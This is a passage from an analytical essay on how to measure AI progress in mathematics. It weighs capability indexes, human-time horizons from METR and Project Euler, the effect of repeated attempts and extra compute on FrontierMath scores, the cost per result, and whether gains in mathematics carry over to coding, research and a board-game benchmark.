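The indexes are also useful for forecasting. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* says that the ECI predicts benchmark scores well, and GPT-6 Astra landed within a point of the line fitted to earlier models. This accuracy shows that the indexes are connected to how well models perform, but not that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability. If we replaced every ability θ with e^θ and adjusted the formula to match, every predicted benchmark score would stay the same, but the straight line on the graph would become an exponential. We therefore can't use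 forecasts of test scores to determine which graph shows the true shape of progress.

The agreement between measures is the best reason to think that the acceleration around 2024 was real. Mathematics, the general index and time horizons all sped up at roughly the same time, and the change coincided with a new way of training models. This is weaker evidence than three independent measures would provide, because these measures test many of the same models, mostly on mathematics and programming, and the general index includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks. A bias in how researchers choose tests could affect them all.

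The steep rise in scores on the 2025 Harvard–MIT contest is partial evidence of rapid improvement, because every model faced the same problems. But the models from before September 2024 all scored so close to zero that their scores don't show how fast they were improving.

AI's progress in mathematics therefore likely sped up in 2024, but the size of the change is much less certain than "two to three times" suggests. The evidence that it has kept speeding up since then is weak. The odds of success have grown at least exponentially under the standard formula, but this finding is limited to a particular set of tests.

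None of these scales measures how far AI has to go, either. According to a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index has no score for a typical human or for human-level AI. A more informative experiment would be to test every major model since 2023 on the same large set of unpublished problems, from easy to extremely hard, with enough at each level that no model scored near 0% or 100%. This would avoid the problem of changing tests, but someone would still have to decide how much harder one problem is than another.

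## Can human working time measure mathematical ability?

One way to measure a problem's difficulty is by how long people take to solve it. In July 2025, when OpenAI announced its gold-medal score at the IMO, its researcher Alexander Wei used this approach to place four tests on one scale. His figures are rough estimates of how long a top human needs for one problem.

| Test | Time per problem |
|---|---|
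| GSM8K | 0.1 minutes |
| MATH | 1 minute |
| AIME | 10 minutes |
| IMO | 100 minutes |

Human working time has a true zero, so unlike an item response theory score, it can meaningfully double. If we know when AI could first solve the problems with the shortest and longest working times, we can calculate a doubling time.

Wei gave no timings to support his figures. The last two are close to the time the exams allow, 12 minutes a question on the AIME and 90 minutes a problem at the IMO, but the best students may need much less.

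### How the start date decides the speed

An increase from 0.1 to 100 minutes is thousandfold, or about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The increase ended in July 2025, but it has several plausible start dates. The last column of the table assumes the same pace continued for another 16 months.

| Start | What happened then | Doubling time | Implied problem length in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
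| October 2021 | OpenAI published GSM8K | 4.5 months | 19 hours |
| March 2023 | OpenAI released GPT-4 | 2.8 months | 86 hours |
| January 2024 | Companies still reported GSM8K scores for new models | 1.8 months | 770 hours |

Answers from the same ladder differ by a factor of 40. Another thousandfold rise would bring AI to problems that take a top human about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. AI would reach them in January 2027 with the latest start date and in April 2029 with the earliest.

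January 2024 is the hardest starting date to defend, because an OpenAI model already handled GSM8K easily in 2023. Starting in October 2021 means the standard of success rises, since the best model then got 55% of GSM8K right, while OpenAI's 2025 model solved five of the six IMO problems. March 2023 is a fairer start, but it still compares a public model with an unreleased one. Among models already public in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in MathArena's test on that year's IMO, with only about 13 of the 42 points, so public models progressed more slowly.

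The ladder can't show whether progress is accelerating either, because the result depends on the estimate of how long a top human takes to solve a typical AIME problem. Suppose AI reached the GSM8K rung in March 2023, the AIME rung in December 2024 and the IMO rung in July 2025. With an estimate of 10 minutes, the doubling time falls from 3.2 months between the first two rungs to 2.1 months between the last two, so progress seems to speed up. With an estimate of 20 minutes, it rises instead, from 2.7 months to 3.0.

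Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI uses a similar measure, which he calls "AGI time". According to The Decoder, he said that two years earlier models could simulate a student's thinking for minutes, and that they could now do so for days or even a week. If "minutes" means 30 minutes and "days" means two eight-hour days, this is five doublings in two years, or one every 4.8 months. If he meant two minutes and a 40-hour week, it is about ten doublings, or one every 2.3 months. Bubeck didn't say how often the models succeed at tasks of these lengths.

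### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has developed a more careful version of the idea for software tasks. The method is appealing, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, because human time puts tests of very different difficulty on one scale. A single graph can then cover both models that could barely write a paragraph and models that write complex programs.

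In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks. It then ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of the question's difficulty.

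With METR's average slope of about 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do an hour's work.

METR's original study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set of tasks and again found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months and that models such as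 GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week.

These recent figures are less certain than the early ones because METR has few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the much longer tasks added in November as "estimated".

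When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, there are also few tasks left to set an upper limit on its estimated ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader's estimate was about 6 hours, so the new model could have been no better, or its horizon could have been eleven times as long. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

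*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had just 14 tasks even in the middle of the range, between one and four hours, where progress in 2025 took place. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small, biased sample of people drawn from its own peers. If those people were slow by the same factor on every task, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would be right. The doubling time would also be wrong if they were especially slow on the long tasks.

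Wei's ladder has the same weaknesses and lacks most of what makes METR's measure informative.

| | Wei's ladder | METR's software measure |
|---|---|---|
| Human times | Round estimates for top humans | Measured for most short tasks, estimated for most long ones |
| Length of each task | One figure for a whole test | A separate figure for every task |
| Success rate | Not stated | 50%, with a second version at 80% |
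| Models | One named result, at the top | A horizon and release date for each model |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | A confidence interval for each model |

### Time horizons for mathematics problems

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to mathematics and found that the horizon on mock AIME papers doubled about every three months. It also found horizons of roughly one to three hours or more for mathematics contests, science questions and software, although some of these are longer than any problem in the tests takes people.

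METR estimated working times for the AIME without timing anyone, though Thomas Kwa timed himself on MATH. Kwa, who had taken the AIME four times at school, estimated how students should divide its 180 minutes among the 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. This gives about 24 minutes for the last question. METR then adjusted for the chance of failure, which it put at 90% on that question for a student ranked around 250th in the United States. If METR used the method it applied to a test of computer use, it divided the 24 minutes by the 10% success rate, and the question counts as about four hours of work.

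On Wei's ladder, an AIME problem takes 10 minutes and an IMO problem takes 100 minutes, so METR's time estimate for a hard AIME question is longer than Wei's for an IMO problem. Wei's estimates are for top humans, while METR's are for a very good student, and METR notes that its times would be shorter for the exam's top scorers.

Times from real solvers are available for Project Euler, a website of mathematics problems that people usually solve by writing a program. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) fitted METR's curve to AI results on 50 of these problems, using the average time of each problem's five fastest solvers as the human time. The longest horizon rose from 0.09 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 a year later, and the trend implied a doubling about every 75 days.

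Holmes and Schmitt call this a descriptive statistic because it rests on only seven record-setting models. The website also measures time from when a problem appears rather than when somebody starts work on it, and some of the solvers may have used AI. The choice of solvers has an even larger effect, as the horizons below show.

| Human time based on | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
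|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest solver | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Fastest 5 | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 107 hours | 38 hours | 45 hours |

The AI results are identical in every row. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tie when measured against the fastest solver, but GPT-5.4's horizon is almost three times as long when they are measured against the fastest 50, a gap of one and a half doublings. Gemini also overtakes Claude. Changing the group of people therefore changes both the absolute lengths and the gaps between models, and could change the doubling time.

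The fitted curves are also unreliable beyond the problems in the data. Only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the leading models' horizons. Besides METR's curve, Holmes and Schmitt tried one that assumes a model has the same risk of making an error it can't recover from in each hour of working time, so its chance of success halves every few hours. On both curves, GPT-5.4 has a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes people a little over four hours. For a problem that takes people 40 hours, its chance is about 6% on METR's curve and about 0.1% on the other.

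### From contest problems to research

Using one scale for school and research mathematics rests on the hope that research takes the same kind of reasoning, only more of it. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) suggests that getting from school mathematics to research "may simply require scaling up the sustained reasoning capability by some large multiple". Geordie Williamson of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute also favours human time as a measure of difficulty. He argues in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) that it matters especially in research, where people may work on a problem on and off for decades without knowing whether they are heading in the right direction.

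Two days after Wei's announcement, Daniel Litt used the same comparison to urge caution. In a comment that Willison (2025) quotes, he pointed out that IMO contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought the obstacles included long-term planning and unclear rewards, which would make a year of research different in kind from an Olympiad problem as well as longer.

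#### Whose time counts

The time a research problem takes depends greatly on what the solver already knows. Richard Schwartz's First Proof problem about Möbius bands, for example, could be quick for someone who knew his earlier proof and take years for someone who didn't.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its human times for software tasks on a capable person with little background on the particular project, such as a new hire. The equivalent in mathematics might be a good mathematician from another field, who could spend most of the time learning definitions that a language model has already seen in training. A long time horizon measured this way could reflect the breadth of the model's training data more than its ability to reason at length.

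Some tasks take people a long time only because people calculate slowly. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, or around three hours at one per second. A simple computer program does it almost instantly, but that doesn't mean the program has the mathematical ability of a person who can work on a problem for three hours.

#### Problems that nobody has solved

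An open problem has no human solving time, because no human has solved it. Ernest Ryu spent more than 40 hours on his optimisation problem without AI and made no progress, then solved it in 12 hours with ChatGPT. We can't tell from his failed attempt whether he would have needed 50 hours alone or 5,000. METR corrects for failed attempts by dividing the time by the success rate, but here that rate is zero, so the result would be infinite.

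The number of years a problem has been open doesn't measure the working time needed to solve it. The unit-distance conjecture was open for 80 years, but mathematicians didn't work on it continuously, and many of them were trying to prove it, although it was false. If we counted those years as working time, AI's horizon would have jumped from about a day to 80 years in May 2026, even though models still failed many problems that mathematicians had solved in weeks.

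Nobody seems to have published a study that timed a panel of mathematicians on research-level problems. Such a study would be expensive. If three people each spent 40 hours on each of 50 problems, it would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person, and many attempts would fail.

First Proof comes closest, because some contributors reported how long their own proofs took, but these reports don't fit well with the idea that problems that take people longer are harder for AI. In June an AI system solved a problem that had taken people at least four weeks, while no system made real progress on another that had taken two weeks of part-time work. Claude Fable 5 also did no worse on FrontierMath's hardest tier than on the others. METR saw the same pattern on a science test that models had nearly saturated, and concluded that it couldn't reliably measure the best models'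 time horizons on that test.

Williamson considers First Proof the most comprehensive picture of AI's research ability but says it hasn't run long enough to extrapolate from. First Proof also tests only the stage of research that Abouzaid and colleagues call the "most well-specified, and most measurable", which is finding and proving answers. It leaves out choosing questions and developing new theories.

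#### Long proofs made of short steps

Suppose a proof takes a mathematician 100 hours and consists of 100 lemmas that take an hour each. A model that proves half of all one-hour lemmas has almost no chance of proving all 100 on the first try. But if Lean checks each attempt and the model can try again, it needs only about 200 attempts on average, provided it is capable of proving every lemma and its failures are random. The same model has a time horizon of one hour or 100 hours, depending on whether it can check its work as it goes.

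The calculation assumes that somebody has already divided the proof into lemmas. In research, finding a division that works is often the hardest part and can take months of failed attempts. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects time horizons to start to "break down" as a concept at around 100 hours, according to AI Productivity, partly because a long project often consists of many shorter tasks that can run in parallel.

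### What a time horizon can support

Human time works best for comparing models on one set of checkable problems, when the same group of people has been timed on all of them. For contest-style mathematics, estimates of the doubling time are fairly close. Holmes and Schmitt's is about two and a half months, METR's is about three, and Wei's ladder gives between 2.8 and 4.5 if we discard the latest start date. All three imply very fast growth on problems that take people up to a few hours. The exact rate is less certain, because two of the estimates use guessed human times and the third changes with the choice of solvers.

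None of them gives a doubling time for research mathematics. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture is far stronger evidence of what AI can do than any Project Euler score, but it can't be plotted on the same graph because nobody knows how many hours people would have needed to find it.

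## How much of the gain comes from spending more compute?

A model that fails a problem may solve it on the tenth try, or after reasoning for ten times as long. Test scores and lists of solved problems therefore depend partly on the amount of computation used. A score can rise because of a better model, longer reasoning, more attempts (including many agents working at once), better tools, or more human help.

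A model's tools and set-up can greatly affect its score. In early 2025 OpenAI said that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath's problems on the first attempt. Epoch AI got only 11% from the same model, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a better program around the model, more computation or a different set of problems. But Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither a more elaborate agent program nor an offline library of research papers improved models' accuracy on another collection of open conjectures.

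Several of these things often change at once. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They also had it expand some proofs after experts commented, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The five or six correct proofs that OpenAI claimed in February therefore reflect human help and selection as well as the model's ability.

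### How models learned to use more time

Longer reasoning helps only if the model can use it well. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH in 2021 did worse when they wrote out their steps. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers later trained models to use longer reasoning well.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets the right answer four times. Training makes the steps in those four attempts more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. If the successful attempts tended to include testing an idea on a small case, or going back after a contradiction, the model will do these things more often next time. Nobody has to write a worked solution or mark individual steps, so a company can repeat the process on every problem that has a checkable answer. Checking and backtracking take extra steps, so the model's reasoning tends to get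 longer as it gets better. (AI companies keep the details of their training secret, so this is a simplified account.)

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, Jason Rute compared the approach to the combination of search and reinforcement learning that already worked for formal proofs, in a discussion on a forum for Lean users (*OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, van Doorn, 2024). By the following summer, OpenAI's Olympiad team had gone from seconds of computation per problem to hours, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The Decoder reports that the same reinforcement learning system helped to train a model that wrote code for nearly ten hours without stopping in a programming contest.

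The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture shows what long reasoning can do. In an email included in Marcus's post *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that the model found the disproof without the elaborate software that earlier systems needed. Mathematicians then picked the counterexample out of a long transcript and rewrote the proof. Thomas Bloom, who read the full output, credited the model's "superhuman levels of patience" and its knowledge of many techniques. More computation lets a model reason for longer, but a 2021 model with the same amount of computation would have made no progress. We therefore can't cleanly separate how much of the result came from a better model and how much came from longer reasoning.

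### Thirty-two attempts at FrontierMath

The effect of more attempts is easier to isolate because researchers can rerun the same model. In October 2025, Epoch AI made 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 and counted the problems it solved at least once.

| Number of runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
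| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

GPT-5 solved some problems often and others never. If it had instead had a 29% chance on every problem, two runs would have solved about half of them and 32 runs nearly all. Epoch AI estimated from the shrinking gains that the share of problems solved would level off below 50% with further runs.

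It then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 try each one 100 more times. All 1,000 attempts failed. If GPT-5 had even a 1% chance of success on each attempt, all 1,000 would fail in only about one in 23,000 such experiments.

A model that fails a problem 32 times may still have a small chance of solving it. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, and needs about 710 attempts to have an even chance of solving the problem at least once. Results that seem to level off after 32 attempts might therefore improve after several thousand, but that would take much more compute.

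The experiment distinguishes how many problems a model can solve from how reliably it solves them. GPT-5 solved 85 problems in a typical run but 134 across all 32 runs. A model that solved those same 134 every time would score 46% on a single run, 17 points higher than GPT-5 typically does, without solving any new problems.

Pooling GPT-5's runs with about 95 runs of other models raised the total to 165 problems, or 57%. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model had solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because ChatGPT Agent was the only one of these systems with web search. Access to a new tool probably added more newly solved problems than many repeated attempts did.

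#### How later models passed the ceiling

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 in March 2026, more than GPT-5 had managed in 32 runs. But 50% is about 145 problems, fewer than the 165 that at least one model had already solved by October 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro's 52% is also below that total. Both records could therefore be explained by greater reliability alone, with the models more consistently solving problems that had already been solved.

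Claude Fable 5's 87% in June is too high for that, because the model must have solved at least 80 problems that no run had solved in October. However, Epoch AI corrected more than 120 problems in these tiers between October and June, so earlier models may have answered many of the 80 correctly without getting credit.

Tier 4 gives clearer evidence that Fable 5 can solve problems earlier models could not. By March, models had solved 20 of its 48 private problems across all runs. The corrected set has 41 problems, including 12 that were changed. Even if all 20 solved problems remained in that set, and earlier models could have solved all 12 changed problems, the total would be at most 32. Fable 5 solved 36, so it must have solved at least four unchanged problems that no model had solved in any run by March.

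### What each result cost

When OpenAI announced its ten August results, it put the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000 in total, or about $200 each. Willison took this to mean up to $2,000 for each problem, but OpenAI was pricing the "total number of tokens" for the whole group. It used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. GPT-6 Astra's own prices turned out to be about twice as high, so $400 each is a fairer figure.

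The $400 figure covers only successful searches. It excludes the manuscripts and Lean proofs, which OpenAI wrote afterwards, and the failed attempts, whose cost OpenAI hasn't disclosed. If OpenAI had spent $400 on every problem it tried and solved 3% of them, each solution would have cost about $13,000, including the failed attempts.

The October results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each, which Leech and colleagues convert, "very very roughly", to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts are included and used as much computation as the successes, each result took about 32 hours, or $1,100 to $11,000. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, two of the most striking results, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, didn't come from the standard procedure. They may therefore have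 cost far more.

The Navier–Stokes result took far more compute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that around 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and found a solution 88 hours after the effort began. They produced about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's attempts at all the problems in the project, including other Millennium Prize problems, used about 300 billion.

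Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, multiplied all 300 billion tokens by Astra's public price to get $15 million. The same calculation for Navier–Stokes alone gives $6.5 million, which fits the estimate of several million dollars that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Other OpenAI executives also said "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

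| Work | Approximate cost per solution | Failures included? | Lean proof included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August 2026 | $200–400 | No | No |
| October 2026 results | $100–1,000 | No | Not stated |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Several million dollars | Failed agents on this problem only | Not stated |
| Astra's benchmark run on FrontierMath Erdős | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| All of Epoch AI's Astra runs on those problems | $44,000 | Yes | Yes |

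The last two rows come from the only project that published the cost of its failed attempts. Epoch AI spent roughly $20,000 on the benchmark run, which produced two solutions within the $300 limit and a third for $405. It spent about $200,000 more on extra attempts, which solved only two more problems. Some of that money went on problems Astra had already solved, so a more careful search would have cost less.

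The Navier–Stokes result cost more than 10,000 times as much as an average August result, so it's a poor guide to how much OpenAI's models improved between the two. Zvi reported that OpenAI's Noam Brown had said in August that the company hadn't spent much on each problem and could "push test-time compute much further". A month later it did, using a new model that it described as significantly more capable.

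People also steered the work. OpenAI's staff told some groups of agents to look for a proof and others to look for a disproof. After a group of nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about fluids without friction, staff moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also passed useful ideas between groups and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The model, the amount of computation and the human help all changed, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra could have succeeded with 10,000 agents, or whether the new model could have succeeded with one.

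### Could older models have done it?

Some results may have arrived in 2026 because that was when someone first asked a model for them. One of the ten August results was that non-sofic groups exist. A sofic group is a system of symmetries that rearrangements of finitely many objects can imitate as closely as you like. Soon after the announcement, Zvi reported that the older models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had also proved this in their ordinary chat interfaces. He called this an overhang, meaning that models could already prove theorems that nobody had asked them for.

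This is weak evidence about what the older models could have done in July. Zvi doesn't give the prompts or say whether the models could look up the published proof. Even without seeing the proof, a model has an easier task if the user knows that such groups exist, because it doesn't have to spend time trying to prove that they don't. The user also knows the problem can be solved, so it is reasonable to keep trying.

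FrontierMath Erdős is a better test, because nobody knew the answers to its problems. Sol, Fable 5 and two other models failed both problems that Astra solved every time. Giving them those two problems wasn't enough to get a solution, at least with a single $300 attempt. The two pieces of evidence are compatible, since older models may have been able to prove some of the August results but not others.

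The wording of the prompt can matter too. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi (2026) reports that OpenAI's October prompt included the instruction that, even for an open problem, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". Without such an instruction, a model might give up early if it has learned from its training data that famous problems are hopeless. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a more neutral prompt, so the size of this effect is unknown.

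The timing of the Navier–Stokes result also depended on when OpenAI decided to try the problem. It started the project on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Without the rumours, it might have given the model the problem months later, and a graph of solved problems would then have shown slower progress even though the model was the same.

### Cheaper solutions, more expensive records

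The price of a given level of performance seems to be falling, though the evidence for mathematics is limited. Between First Proof's June and October rounds, the cost per solved problem fell from $23 to about $5 for OpenAI's entry and from $457 to $210 for ProofCouncil. First Proof used new problems in each round, so these costs aren't strictly for the same level of performance.

A model that costs more per token can still be the cheaper way to solve a problem. Astra costs about twice as much per token as Sol, but it solved Problem 74 for an average of $159, while Sol failed to solve it with $300.

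At the same time, the cost of the most impressive results rose from hundreds of dollars in August to millions in September. The two trends are compatible because, as easy results get cheaper, a company can buy many more of them, as OpenAI did in October, or spend the same money on a problem that used to be out of reach. Both produce more headlines without showing how much a fixed budget can achieve.

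### What a fair trend would hold constant

To measure how fast models improve, researchers would have to give each one the same unpublished problems, tools, human help and number of attempts. They would also have to fix the budget in either dollars or tokens. Gains on a fixed dollar budget reflect both better models and lower prices, which is the combination a customer cares about. A fixed token budget removes the effect of price changes, but favours models that use more computation per token.

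It would be better to test every model at several budgets, such as $3, $30 and $300 per problem. If a new model scored as well with $30 as its predecessor did with $300, the price of that performance would have fallen tenfold. We could also see whether the new model solved problems that the old one couldn't at any of the three budgets.

No published mathematics trend meets all these conditions. The corrected version of FrontierMath comes fairly close. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that every model gets the same problems, tools and million-token limit. But models can use different numbers of tokens within that limit, and a million tokens from one model can cost many times as much as a million from another. The statistical indexes that show separate trends for reasoning models and other models don't hold computation constant either.

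FrontierMath Erdős fixes the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, and it charges each model at its standard prices, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page. In the first run, though, Epoch AI used Sol's prices for Astra because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's, and Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch AI later discarded the solution that had cost more than $300, but it couldn't correct for how Astra had spread its spending while being shown the wrong balance. A larger problem is that four of the five models scored zero, so the benchmark can't yet show a trend.

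## Does fast progress in mathematics mean fast progress elsewhere?

Fast progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving elsewhere. AI has also improved quickly at some other tasks that a program can score, such as coding and strategy games. But the models that solve nearly all of FrontierMath still fail most long tasks modelled on real jobs, and the tests of those tasks are too new to show how fast AI is improving at them.

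### The argument from difficulty

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, makes the boldest case for a link in an essay he posted days after the announcement of the Riemann proof. He starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to ace the AIME. Wang argues that the hardest AIME problems take more intelligence than most engineers and business people need in their daily work. He concludes that AI by then had enough intelligence for those jobs but lacked knowledge of each field, context and practical skill. Raj recounts that companies worked on these gaps over the next two years, and AI became strong at coding and cybersecurity.

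Wang then applies the same reasoning to the Riemann hypothesis. He thinks many physicists would agree that the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison, according to Business Today. He argues that if the hardest problems in nearly every other field are easier than this one, intelligence isn't the obstacle there either. The remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", where plumbing presumably means connecting a model to the data and tools it needs. He concludes that AI will probably outperform the best people in nearly every field. He also considers AI research much easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so he expects models to automate it and improve themselves.

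Some mathematicians share his premise. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) calls mathematics "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

Sébastien Bubeck makes a more modest argument, one that doesn't require ranking fields, that other fields also need long reasoning without mistakes. If training on mathematics teaches a model to check its steps and go back after a contradiction, the same habits could help it read a contract or plan an experiment.

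Wang assumes that tasks can be put in a single order of difficulty for people, and that an AI that can do a hard task can also do all the easier ones. That assumption has failed before, for example when Claude Opus 4.6 got many picture problems from a middle-school contest wrong. The history Wang cites also supports him less than it seems to, because mastering the AIME didn't by itself make AI good at coding. Companies then spent two years working on what was missing.

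The gaps he lists could also make up most of the work. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, one for thinking and nine for trials. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would save only one year. According to Epoch AI, JS Denain and Anson Ho similarly criticize predictions that automated AI research will rapidly bring nanotechnology and fast spacecraft. They say these predictions often rest on AI getting more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build.

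### Cheap and certain feedback

The opposing argument is that mathematics suits AI unusually well. The neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026) points out in the post *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that a model working in Lean can try any number of approaches without risk of accepting a false proof. It can therefore prove small lemmas and safely build on them. In science, a model would need data, and nobody can have perfect confidence in data.

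For example, suppose a model has 100 ideas and one of them is right. If it writes each one as a Lean proof, Lean will reject the 99 wrong ones. In biology, each idea might need an experiment that takes months. If the experiments wrongly support a false idea 5% of the time, about five false ideas will pass along with the true one, so a positive result will be right only about one time in six. Those errors will carry over into anything the model builds on the results.

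Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit quickly because much of physics is getting the mathematics right, but says that a missing proof almost never holds up progress in biology. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* similarly places fields on a scale from deductive to inductive. Theoretical computer science, which is entirely deductive, had a series of major AI results in November. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, but this is weak evidence because physicists haven't produced one either.

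Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, takes a position between these two. According to Zvi, he thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He and Wang both predict fast progress in coding and AI research. The disagreement matters in law and much of biology, because tests there are slow, expensive or open to dispute.

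### Coding, AI research and games

The acceleration that Epoch AI found around 2024 doesn't show which of these views is right. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Companies have deliberately trained models in both fields, where a program can check the work.

The fourth measure, built from the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning programs, and a computer scores them on how accurately they classify data. Automatic scoring therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make progress accelerate. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have sped up because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed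 a change of pace. The analysis also predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The best models at mathematics are not always the best at programming, so skill at one does not simply carry over to the other. Claude models have usually been stronger at software than at mathematics, though Epoch AI found that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found the opposite pattern for Astra, which scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software.

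These gaps are small. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, Astra's six-point gap is about five months of progress. A model that leads in one field is rarely far behind in the other. This could mean that ability in one field carries over to the other, or just that every company trains its models on both. By design, though, both scores rise at the same overall pace, so we can't use them to tell which field has improved faster.

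General indexes also differ on how much Astra improved outside mathematics. Willison reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra a general score of 61 at launch, the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra had solved open problems that Sol failed to solve. Astra was four points ahead of Sol on Epoch AI's general index, but that index includes some mathematics benchmarks.

There is less evidence on AI research. *Introducing AutoResearchExam* presents a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning problems from the company Bespoke Labs, on which Astra took an early lead and kept it. This fits the idea that a strong mathematical model is also good at AI research, but it is one ranking on one new test. Understanding AI suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation needed to improve AI models, so faster AI progress could follow, but adds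 that nobody knows for sure.

#### Learning a board game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models learn from experience. They repeatedly play the opening section of *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness, and take notes. The game is fairly obscure, so models are unlikely to have seen much advice on it in training. The score is the number of objectives they complete, out of 21.

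In July 2026, Ou and Burnham reported in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* that AI models hardly improved over as many as 30 playthroughs. They were especially bad at managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | About 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
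| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

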